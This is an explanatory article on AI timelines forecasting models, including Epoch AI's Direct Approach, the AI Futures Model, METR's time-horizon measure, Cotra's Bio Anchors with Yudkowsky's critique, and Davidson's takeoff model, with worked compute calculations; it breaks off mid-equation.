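# AI timelines simulators: what they model and how their forecasts are used to set priorities

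## What an AI timelines simulator is

An AI timelines simulator is a model that estimates when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability. The user supplies assumptions, such as how fast spending on AI chips will grow, and the model returns a date or, more often, a range of dates with probabilities. Several of these models run on public websites with sliders that let visitors enter their own assumptions. People who work on AI safety care about the results because a plan that makes sense if they have fifteen years may not make sense if they have only two.

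The event being forecast is usually transformative AI, meaning AI that would have very large effects on the economy or on science. That definition is too vague to forecast a date for, so each simulator uses a more precise milestone. The *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which the research organisation Epoch AI put online in 2023, uses a broad one, AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did if it were widely deployed. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, uses a narrower one, the Automated Coder (AC), which is AI that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using for coding. Because their milestones differ, two simulators can show different years without contradicting each other.

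Dates also come from expert surveys, which collect researchers' own estimates, and from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus, which pool their users' guesses. In a review of published forecasts, Epoch AI classed both as judgment-based, separate from forecasts produced by an explicit calculation. The difference matters most to people who disagree with a forecast. If they think a survey's date is too early, they can only discount it, but with a simulator they can look for the assumption responsible, change it and see how far the date moves.

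A written scenario, unlike a simulator, tells a story. The best known, *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes in dated episodes how AI overtakes humans at every cognitive task during 2027. Numerical forecasts accompany the story, but they did not generate its plot. Co-author Eli Lifland explained in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the team carried its computing forecasts more or less straight into the story. The team calculated arrival dates later, when moving the plot to another year would have required a lot of rewriting, so those calculations mainly serve to explain its reasoning. A story also has to include specific details that are each improbable. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in the scenario end up with.

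### The parts of a simulator

Most simulators have four parts. The first is a milestone, and the second is a requirement, the quantity that must be reached before the milestone counts as achieved. The requirement is usually an amount of computing. The third part is a set of inputs that grow towards the requirement each year: money, chips and better algorithms. Nobody knows the requirement or the growth rates precisely, so the fourth part is a sampling step, which runs the calculation many times with different values and collects the milestone dates.

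The basic quantity in an AI timelines simulator is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It rises when companies spend more and when chips deliver more operations per dollar. A simulator must also account for algorithmic progress, which happens when researchers find ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. If a new method halves the operations needed for a given performance, a company benefits as much as if it had doubled its number of chips.

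Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. Epoch AI described it as the amount of physical computing that the same performance would take if algorithms had not improved. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, starts from computing that grows 2.6-fold a year and software that becomes 5 times as efficient each year. Together, those rates make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. Thomas Kwa, who built the model, chose both rates partly by asking around, and he noted that estimates of algorithmic progress remain highly uncertain.

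A timelines simulator models the inputs to AI progress instead of extending a trend in past performance by date because, as Lifland argued on AXRP, the passage of time does not itself cause progress. AI companies have been expanding their chip purchases and research staff faster than they can sustain into the 2030s, which should slow progress, while AI that speeds up AI research should quicken it. Unlike a trend extended by date, a model based on inputs can represent both effects.

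### Time horizon

A simulator still needs a way to estimate how much effective compute is enough. Early models compared AI with the human brain. Several later ones use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR's researchers take a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record or estimate how long each takes a skilled person. They then run an AI system on the same tasks. The system almost always succeeds on tasks that take people under a minute, and succeeds less often as the tasks get longer. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results and find the task length at which it crosses 50%, or 80% for a stricter figure. A 50% horizon of two hours means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, regardless of how long the system itself takes.

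Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP and worked at METR when he recorded the interview, pointed out that the human times behind the measure come only from people who succeeded. Even a task that only one person in 10,000 could finish in an hour would count as a one-hour task. He put the latest horizon at about 14 hours and said that the task set was almost too easy to measure longer ones.

To use the horizon in a simulator, the modeller picks a length that would correspond to the milestone, then estimates how much more effective compute it would take to get there. Both steps rely heavily on judgment. Researchers also dispute whether the benchmark resembles real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam used data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google to argue that real research tasks are messier than test tasks. He found that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more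 slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, a simulator based on the benchmark will date its milestone too early, unless the modeller has set the required horizon long enough to compensate.

### A worked example

The arithmetic at the centre of a simulator is short. Take some invented numbers. The milestone requires 10,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. Better hardware and higher spending together multiply training compute by 5 each year, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. After t years it has grown by a factor of 15^t, and the milestone arrives when that factor reaches 10,000:

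t = log(10,000) ÷ log(15) = 4 ÷ 1.176 ≈ 3.4 years

If the requirement was a thousand times too low and should have been 10 million, the wait becomes 7 ÷ 1.176, or about 6 years. Correcting the error adds a little over two and a half years, because effective compute grows a thousandfold in about that time. If the requirement stays at its original value but algorithms improve 6-fold a year instead of 3-fold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year and the wait drops to 2.7 years.

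The AI Futures Project has published a calculation of almost this form. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, put it at 2 in August 2026 and guessed that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20. He estimated that the uplift minus one doubles every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028 for the Automated Coder. Of the three inputs, the current uplift is the least certain. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, while a survey of Anthropic's staff had averaged 4.

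### From one date to a spread of dates

A single answer of 3.4 years hides how unsure the inputs were. Suppose the requirement might equally well be 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 times today's effective compute. Suppose also that algorithms might stall completely, keep improving 3-fold a year, or improve 9-fold, so that effective compute grows 5-, 15- or 45-fold. That makes nine equally likely combinations, each with its own waiting time in years:

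| Requirement (multiple of today's effective compute) | Growth of 5x a year | Growth of 15x a year | Growth of 45x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 100,000 | 7.2 | 4.3 | 3.0 |

Five of the nine results fall within four years, so the chance of arrival by then is 5/9, or 56%. The median, the value with as many results below it as above, is still 3.4 years. A percentile is the date by which that percentage of the results have reached the milestone, so the 10th percentile is an early date and the 90th is a late one.

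The quickest result comes 1.6 years before the median and the slowest 3.8 years after it, even though the inputs were spaced by equal factors on either side of the central guess, because slow growth lengthens the wait more than fast growth shortens it. Real forecasts are also skewed toward later dates. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project gave a further reason for this: growth in computing and research staff is projected to slow over time, which spreads the late outcomes over many more years.

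An AI timelines simulator draws each uncertain input at random from a range the modeller has specified, then calculates the date when AI reaches a given milestone. It repeats this process hundreds or thousands of times, a method called Monte Carlo sampling. The model's probability that the milestone arrives by 2035 is the share of runs that reach it by then.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model works much like the toy version. In each run, it multiplies three quantities for every year: A, the gain in algorithmic efficiency; I, the dollars spent on the largest training run; and F, the number of operations a dollar buys. The model counts transformative AI as achieved in the first year when A × I × F exceeds the requirement, T.

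T comes from a scaling law, an empirical formula for how a language model's errors shrink as it gets more parameters and data. Epoch AI used it to estimate how much computing would yield a model whose writing a human judge could not tell from an expert's over about the length of a scientific paper. The group polled its own staff to decide how long that text should be and how much slower a human judge is than an ideal one. The method gives an upper bound, since automated reasoning may be possible with less computing than it takes to imitate people. The group therefore moved the whole range of requirements closer to 10^25 operations, roughly the size of the largest training run of the day. It multiplied the gap in orders of magnitude by 5/7, a factor that does not come from the scaling law, so a requirement of 10^32 became 10^30.

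Unlike in the toy version, the inputs cannot grow forever. Spending on a single training run has to stay under some small share of world output, and there is a limit to how efficient algorithms can become. The model therefore replaces a growing value v with l × (1 − e^(−v/l)), where l is the limit. This hardly changes the value while v is far below l, but as v grows past l, the result flattens out just under the limit. In some runs the inputs level off before they reach the requirement, so the milestone does not come within the period the model covers.

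With the default settings, the model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. The 10th percentile was 2025, the median 2029 and the 90th percentile 2084. The absence of transformative AI by the end of 2025 is only weak evidence against the model, since it arrived that early in just a tenth of the runs. The 55-year gap between the median and the 90th percentile is a better indication of how uncertain the method's forecasts are.

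### Why people build them

The AI Futures Project's first reason for building a model is that it makes explicit how its members weigh the many considerations behind their views, which they would otherwise do in their heads. They also guessed that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone, but gave no figures. A large model can make the reasoning harder to see. Kwa built his eight-parameter version at METR partly because the AI Futures Model, with 33 parameters, had become hard to follow.

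Simulators also help identify which assumptions most affect a forecast. When Kwa varied his inputs one at a time, two moved the date most: how quickly further software improvements become harder to find, and how readily better AI turns into more automated work. The relative weight of human labour and computing in research made little difference. He also found that a single parameter in the AI Futures Model, which governs whether each doubling of the time horizon comes more easily than the last, could shift the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's note adds that the time horizon is probably too poorly defined to estimate that parameter reliably. These findings weaken confidence in the model's headline date.

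Some simulators are designed more for exploring different conditions than for predicting a specific year. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* has a playground where visitors enter parameters and see how the main variables change. *GATE* (2025), an economic model, lets users combine assumptions about AI with policy interventions and compare the results.

A model lets a forecaster say which input new evidence has changed and by how much. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because of new measurements. He had also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.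 Forecasts also move when the forecasting model itself is revised. When the same group replaced its *AI 2027* model in December 2025, the forecast for full coding automation moved three to five years later, and corrections to the modelling changed the group's views more than events in the world did.

A model that states probabilities in advance can also be shown to be wrong. In November 2026, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, was running at about twice its historical rate, largely because of help from AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even their model's most aggressive distribution had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by that date. They then sharply shortened their timelines. Outsiders cannot easily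 judge whether they were right to do so, because Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### The model's date and the author's date

The people who build a simulator may hold forecasts that differ from its output. Epoch AI warned that the output of its Direct Approach model was not its authors' all-things-considered view, meaning the probabilities they would give after allowing for whatever the model leaves out. The AI Futures Project publishes both kinds of forecast. In December 2025 its model, run with Lifland's own inputs, gave a median of late 2030 for automated coding. His all-things-considered median was mid-2032, and he explained the difference mostly by mistakes he had not yet found and by possible shortages of training data, which the model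 did not represent. A similar adjustment had worked well with the group's previous model. By November 2026, however, he and his co-authors all expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers, a more demanding milestone than automated coding, to arrive some time in 2027, so for now his adjustment appears to have moved his forecast in the wrong direction.

Kokotajlo handled the same problem differently, by keeping the model's median and widening the range on both sides. This left a 6% chance that general AI would still not exist in 2050. This sort of judgment matters more at the late end of the distribution than at the early end. In the forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026, Kokotajlo's 10th percentile for the Automated Coder was January 2027 and Lifland's was June 2027. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030 and Lifland's was October 2070.

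Newspapers have confused these distinctions. The year in the title of *AI 2027* was Kokotajlo's mode, the single most likely year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median had already moved to 2028 when the scenario came out, and other members of the team had later medians still. When the new model appeared, the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and others compared the old mode with a new median and reported the difference as a change of mind. The group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that these outlets also took the date on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, when the default settings at the time were Lifland's. The group has since switched the defaults to Kokotajlo's.

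## Bio Anchors: comparing the compute needed with the compute available

Ajeya Cotra wrote the best-known timelines model of the early 2020s, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually shortened to Bio Anchors, while she was a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work. She released it in a post called *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), where she warned that the numbers were still in flux and did not represent the foundation's institutional view. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which she moved a decade earlier in 2022. The model's structure has lasted better than its original forecast. Cotra estimated how much computing transformative AI would need and how much a developer could afford each year, then looked for the year when the affordable amount would overtake the amount needed.

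Cotra's milestone was a single trained model that, if run in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She thought a transformation was more likely to come from many AI systems working together. But she could estimate the cost of a single training run, and if a cheaper route exists, somebody will probably take it first.

### The compute needed

The human brain is the one known example of general intelligence, so Cotra asked how much computing went into producing it. She interpreted this question in six ways, which she called anchors.

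Three of the anchors start from the computing speed of the adult brain. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy, had estimated that it performs the equivalent of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. As Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), the middle of that range comes from multiplying the brain's roughly 10^15 synapses by about one firing a second and about one operation per firing. Cotra raised the figure to 10^16 operations a second, guessing that an artificial network would use its computing less efficiently than a brain does. A network of that size would have around 10^15 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, had about 10^11.

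Training such a network takes far more computing than running it, because the network has to work through an enormous number of examples. The cost is a product of three quantities:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the network performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second (three or four words, for a reader). D is the number of examples, which Cotra derived from a scaling law. H is the effective horizon length, or how many subjective seconds of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has made it better or worse. With her central values for F and D, training takes roughly H × 10^30 operations.

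The horizon length, H, was the largest source of uncertainty in the report. If a model can learn to write a book by learning to write good sentences, it gets feedback within seconds. If it has to finish the book before it gets feedback, each example takes thousands of times more compute. Cotra split the possibilities into a short horizon (one second to about 17 minutes), a medium one (up to about 12 days) and a long one (up to about 32 years), and within each range she treated every order of magnitude as equally likely. According to Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, thought the report erred towards horizons that were too long.

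The other three anchors avoid some of these steps. The lifetime anchor treats childhood and early adulthood as the training run. Multiplying 10^15 operations a second by the billion or so seconds it takes to grow up gives 10^24 operations, only slightly more than it took to train GPT-3. Cotra considered this much too low, because human designs are usually less efficient than natural ones and because a requirement that small would have made existing systems serious candidates for transformative AI. Her adjusted median was about 10^28.

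The evolution anchor is the total computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. Animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, with some 10^20 alive at any moment, each performing about 10^5 operations a second, the rate for a nematode worm. Multiplying these gives about 10^41 operations.

The genome anchor assumes a network that matches the brain's processing speed but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact genomes that build large brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. A network with far fewer parameters needs far fewer training examples, but each example is long because it takes much of a lifetime to judge a genome.

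| Anchor | What it measures | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computing from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-speed network, genome-sized parameter count | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
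| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within months or years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six anchors are much too low. The medians come from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* (2022) and the weights from Alexander, who entered them into Cotra's spreadsheet to reproduce her result. Epoch AI gives 15% for the short horizon and 20% for the long one, the reverse of Alexander's weights. The two summaries agree on everything else, including the 65% total for the three horizons.

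The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and the distributions together run from 10^24 to 10^52. People disagreed about whether it made sense to combine estimates so far apart. In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a review of an early draft from April 2020, David Roodman's main criticism was of this "ecumenical" approach.

### The compute available

Three trends determine how large a training run someone can afford. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 operations. Cotra assumed that the price of computing would halve every two and a half years until it had fallen by a factor of a million, then level off. Chip prices had recently been falling more slowly, but she expected new chips to restore the faster trend.

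Bio Anchors assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that this figure would then double every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest national economy's GDP. The limit was based on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project, which at its peak cost the United States about 0.5% of its GDP.

The third trend is algorithmic efficiency. Cotra's main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who measured how much computing later programs needed to match the image-recognition performance of AlexNet, a program from 2012. By 2019 they needed 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving, every two to three years. She reasoned that large groups of researchers had worked directly on that image benchmark, whereas nobody could yet measure progress on a transformative model. She also capped the total gain at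 a different level for each anchor. In the report she admitted that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component.

For example, a training run that needs 10^33 operations with 2020 algorithms would have cost $10^16, or ten quadrillion dollars, at 2020 prices. If hardware prices and the number of operations needed both halve every two and a half years, each halves eight times by 2040. The cost then falls by a factor of 2^16, or about 65,000, to roughly $150 billion. The largest training budget, doubling every two years from $1 billion in 2025, reaches about $180 billion by 2040, so the run becomes affordable around that year.

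To turn this into a probability, Cotra calculated the share of her distribution of requirements that lay below the largest affordable run in each year. In the example, that means adding up the weight on requirements below 10^33. The lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have 25% of the weight, fall mostly below that level, as does about half of the genome anchor. The total is a roughly 30% chance that the required run is affordable by 2040.

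The full model gave probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Epoch AI's review lists 2031 as the 10th percentile and 2052 as the median, with the 90th percentile after 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She thought the model was too optimistic about the first few years, when a shortage of data or the need for testing might delay a developer who could already afford the computing. She also thought it was too pessimistic about dates fifty years away, since researchers would probably have found another route by then. She treated the result as a rough central estimate, and it was close to her overall view at the time.

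### How far the weights move the date

Alexander reran the model with his own assumptions. He preferred the lifetime anchor to the genome anchor, and he gave five anchors 20% each and one, apparently the genome anchor, nothing. He also cut the spending limit to 0.1% of gross domestic product, lowered economic growth from 3% a year to 2%, slowed the fall in hardware prices to a halving every three and a half years, and sped up algorithmic progress so that the compute needed halved every year and a half. Together, these changes moved the median from 2052 to about 2065.

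The new weights probably account for very little of the 13-year delay. With the anchors in order of their requirements, as in the table, Cotra's weights for the first three add up to 35%, so the 50% mark falls in the middle of the medium-horizon anchor. Alexander's weights for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors add up to 40%, so the 50% mark also falls in the middle of that anchor. The comparison is approximate because the anchors' ranges overlap, but it suggests that the delay came mostly from slower spending and more expensive hardware.

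Even much more drastic weights have a limited effect on the date. Suppose someone puts all the weight on one anchor and takes its median as the requirement. With the same simplified trends as before, and Cotra's limit on spending, the short horizon gives a date of about 2037, the medium horizon 2044 and the long horizon 2054. (These dates leave out her limits on algorithmic gains, so they are some years earlier than her full model's.) The requirement is 100,000 times larger for the long horizon than for the short one, and the date is 17 years later. While all three trends continue, affordable effective compute grows about two and a half times a year, so a thousandfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than eight years. Each order of magnitude adds a longer delay once spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s. Cotra's own aggressive and conservative versions of the model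 had medians of 2040 and 2090.

Alexander was uneasy that such different anchors produced such similar dates. Four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, as did Metaculus forecasters and a survey of 352 AI experts. Fast growth explains much of the agreement between the anchors, because it turns enormous differences in estimated compute into differences of a few decades. The agreement is therefore poor evidence that any of the anchors is right. Fast growth also makes the date depend heavily on the growth rates, which Cotra had given less attention than the anchors.

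### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI safety, thought the whole approach was mistaken. He argued this in a fictional dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), which opens with an earlier forecast of the same kind. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected computers to match the brain's processing power. Computers reached that level in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

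Cotra could answer that Moravec had counted the compute needed to run a brain-sized system but not the compute needed to train it. Yudkowsky thought that even more careful estimates of the brain could not narrow down the date at all. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody predicts that human-level AI will arrive when a computer can draw 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy differently. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation differently too. He wrote that "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock", since nobody knew how the brain turns computation into thought or how the first general AI would.

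He also objected to the smooth trend in algorithmic efficiency. He argued that the people who build general AI will use a method nobody has thought of yet, rather than the methods of 2020 with a few times less computing. If progress were only a steady halving of the computing needed, researchers in 2021 should have been able to reproduce any modern result with the techniques of 2006 and about fifty times the computing, which he considered plainly false. Separately, he expected AI to arrive earlier than Cotra did, mainly because a new method could greatly reduce the computing required.

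Karnofsky replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of this was aimed at an assumption Cotra had not made, that developers would use the methods of 2020. She had argued that by the time developers can afford the brute-force route, somebody will have taken either that route or a cheaper one, which makes the date a soft upper limit. He had already defended this reading in an essay for sceptics, where he argued that the anchors are for "bounding, not pinpointing" the date. As for the comparison with watts, he would take a forecast based on power seriously if AI reliably improved as it used more power and was approaching the brain's consumption, and he thought computation met both conditions.

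Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed most sharply about whether brute-force scaling would work at all. An upper limit is useful only if a scaled-up network eventually becomes generally intelligent. Yudkowsky suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that a fairly similar design, with enough computing and a few decades of new ideas, was a strong contender for reaching general intelligence.

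Other researchers defended the reliance on computing. Carl Shulman pointed out that the computing available to AI researchers had grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so computing was the natural quantity to model. More computing also lets researchers find and test better algorithms. Paul Christiano, who had advised Cotra on the report, used chess to compare progress in algorithms and hardware. A modern program could win the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while modern hardware would make the same computing more than 1,000 times cheaper. But he conceded that the comparison looks very different at modern playing strength, because nobody can scale the old programs up to that level. Mark Xu suggested that both results could hold if each algorithm improves with computing only up to a point and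 a new one helps mainly by raising that point. Progress would then look smooth only as long as researchers kept finding the next algorithm in time.

Yudkowsky's last argument was that Cotra's date was suspicious because it was thirty years away. A half-joking rule named after the writer Charles Platt holds that people always forecast strong AI for thirty years ahead. Karnofsky answered that his own median was forty years away, and that people he knew had used the same report to reach estimates of fifteen years or less. He also thought that Moravec's 1988 forecast of AI by 2010 deserved more credit, since it was remarkably good for its time if AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect.

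### What held up and what the model left out

More of the structure of Cotra's model held up than her critics expected. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits her with foreseeing that AI would keep improving as developers trained larger models with more compute. Better algorithms still acted mostly as a multiplier on compute, as she had assumed, and no entirely different approach displaced deep learning. Her forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close. A median in the 2050s now looks about two decades too late, mainly because algorithms improved much faster than she had allowed for.

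Yudkowsky was therefore right that the date was too late, but not for the reason he emphasised, because the extra speed came from steady improvements to the kind of system Cotra had described. Karnofsky's upper limit looks sound so far, but it may turn out to be decades later than the actual date, so it doesn't much help someone deciding what to do in the next five years.

Cotra revised her forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), long before this comparison was possible. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. These were her personal probabilities, not the output of a new model run. Some of the changes corrected inputs. She had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, an error that shifts the simplified calculation above by about two and a half years. She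 also gave real weight to the idea that little more than a brain-sized language model, with a horizon of about one second, might be enough. Her original short-horizon anchor had averaged about 32 seconds.

One correction instead raised the estimate of the compute needed. Cotra had assumed that a model with N parameters needs data in proportion to N^0.8, but researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, found in 2022 that the best use of a fixed amount of compute has data growing in proportion to N. Because Cotra based the size of the model on the brain, the new rule meant that training would take more compute. Some readers objected that discovering a better way to train models should only reduce the compute needed, since developers could always keep using the old one. The method is open to this objection because it fixes the size of the network first, even if a smaller network trained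 on more data would do the same job.

Her most important change was to the milestone. In 2020 she had pictured a system that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most AI research would be enough. If researchers were ten years away from building an AI scientist, but first built an AI that made their field progress ten times as fast, those ten years of work would take one. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them, and programming suits AI particularly well because examples are plentiful and feedback comes quickly.

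The 2020 model could not represent AI speeding up its own development. Spending, hardware and algorithms depended only on the year, so an AI system that could do half the work of a research laboratory would not have made any of them improve or grow faster. Cotra listed this among the report's open questions, and Karnofsky noted in 2021 that AI might help pay for its successors or make their computing cheaper. How much the omission matters depends on what limits AI research. Commenters on Cotra's update pointed out that experiments need computing as well as people, and that replacing every researcher with software would not provide more chips.

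## The Full Takeoff Model: adding AI that speeds up AI research

Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, built the Full Takeoff Model, which adds the feedback that Bio Anchors lacked. In it, AI systems that can do only part of human work already help to design chips, improve algorithms and enlarge the economy. The model, described in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), keeps Cotra's estimates of the computing needed, with small adjustments. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and built the public playground, which also has an interactive description of the model's equations.

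Davidson's milestone is AI that could readily automate all cognitive tasks, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that using AI for a task would be profitable and that an organisation could make the necessary changes within a year. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies as the work requires. The milestone can be reached before employers have replaced any workers.

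He was mainly interested in takeoff, which he measured as the time between AI that could automate 20% of these tasks and AI that could automate all of them. At 20%, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world economy of roughly $100 trillion.

### Distance and speed

Takeoff time is roughly a distance divided by a speed. The distance is the extra effective compute it takes to train AI for all cognitive tasks rather than 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was that, with 2020 algorithms, training would take 10^36 operations for all tasks and 10^32 for 20%. The gap is four orders of magnitude, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible.

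The evidence for the size of the gap is weak. Training GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute as training GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that going from 20% to 100% might take two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Comparing brain sizes suggests a smaller gap. A brain 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would add about 120, if one extrapolates "heroically", as he put it. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, which is only two orders of magnitude. The gap is more than five orders of magnitude, however, if AI can learn 20% of tasks from feedback within seconds but needs months of feedback to learn the rest.

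The speed of AI progress depends on spending, chips and algorithms, as in Bio Anchors, but spending doesn't follow a fixed schedule. When AI can automate 6% of tasks, companies and governments "wake up" to its value. From then on, the labour and equipment in hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%, and the labour in software research by 25% instead of 20%. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run also triples each year until it reaches a cap.

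Davidson used past data to estimate how much progress this effort would produce. Each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research had led to roughly five doublings in operations per dollar. For software, each doubling of cumulative spending had led to roughly 1.25 doublings in efficiency, but that figure relied on an estimate of spending growth that he called shaky.

AI labour then multiplies the human effort. If AI can do half the tasks in a research field, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the field's output. AI can also do far more of its own half than people did, but the extra work helps less and less because the human half limits total output. Davidson's best guess is that even unlimited AI labour would raise output only another fourfold, so the total gain is between twofold and eightfold. In general, if AI does a share x of the tasks, research output rises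 by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. That factor is 1.25 to 2 when AI does 20% of the tasks and 4 to 64 when it does 75%, so most of the acceleration comes late in the takeoff.

Even AI that can do every cognitive task can speed up research only so much, because research also needs equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AI labour without any new equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. Software research is similarly limited by the computing power available for experiments.

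In a simple version of the calculation where people do all the research, closing the gap of four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. The full model includes more bottlenecks, which raise this to 12 years. AI's contribution to research and the economy then reduces it to five.

### The 10,000 runs

Those five years come from Davidson's best guess for every input. For the Monte Carlo analysis, Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input from between a conservative and an aggressive value. Some inputs were correlated; for example, if spending on software research grew quickly in a run, spending on hardware research usually did too. The modellers redrew most of the inputs whenever a combination implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. Redrawing lowered the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude to 3.3 and helped to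 shorten the median takeoff.

The main analysis took the requirement for full automation from an adjusted version of Cotra's distribution, with a median of about 10^36 operations. An aggressive variant used a median of about 10^31.

| Percentile | Year of full automation, main run | Year of full automation, aggressive run | Takeoff in years, main run | Takeoff in years, aggressive run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
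| 10th | 2029 | 2027 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 20th | 2032 | 2028 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 50th | 2043 | 2033 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| 80th | 2070 | 2044 | 7.6 | 3.9 |
| 90th | 2100 or later | 2054 | 12.5 | 6.1 |

The takeoff figures cover only runs that reach full automation before 2100. Reducing the median requirement 100,000-fold brings the median date forward by ten years.

The median of 2043 is also ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors median. A comparison using Davidson's best guesses shows why. With a requirement of 10^36, Bio Anchors gives 2050 and the Full Takeoff Model gives 2044. AI's help before full automation brings the date forward by about six years and faster growth in training spending by about two, while other changes in the model delay it slightly.

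A larger gap makes takeoff slower but can bring full automation earlier. If the requirement for all tasks stays at 10^36, a larger gap lets AI do 20% of tasks with less computing, so it starts helping sooner.

Davidson tested which assumptions mattered most by varying each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the gap, then the penalty for adding researchers who work in parallel and the returns to software research. Smaller effects came from how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how much the remaining human tasks hold up research, and whether AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer. That last possibility brought the best-guess date forward by about five years. The ranking is for the length of takeoff and does not show which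 inputs most affect the date of full automation.

Davidson's own forecast kept a median takeoff of three years but had a wider range than the model's, from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 at the 90th. He allowed for a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which the model cannot represent, and for delays in collecting data and putting AI to use, which it ignores.

### When the loop sustains itself

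He also expected less than a year between full automation and superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks. A short calculation shows why he expected this and which assumptions his forecast depends on.

Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the cumulative research effort that has gone into it:

S ∝ R^r

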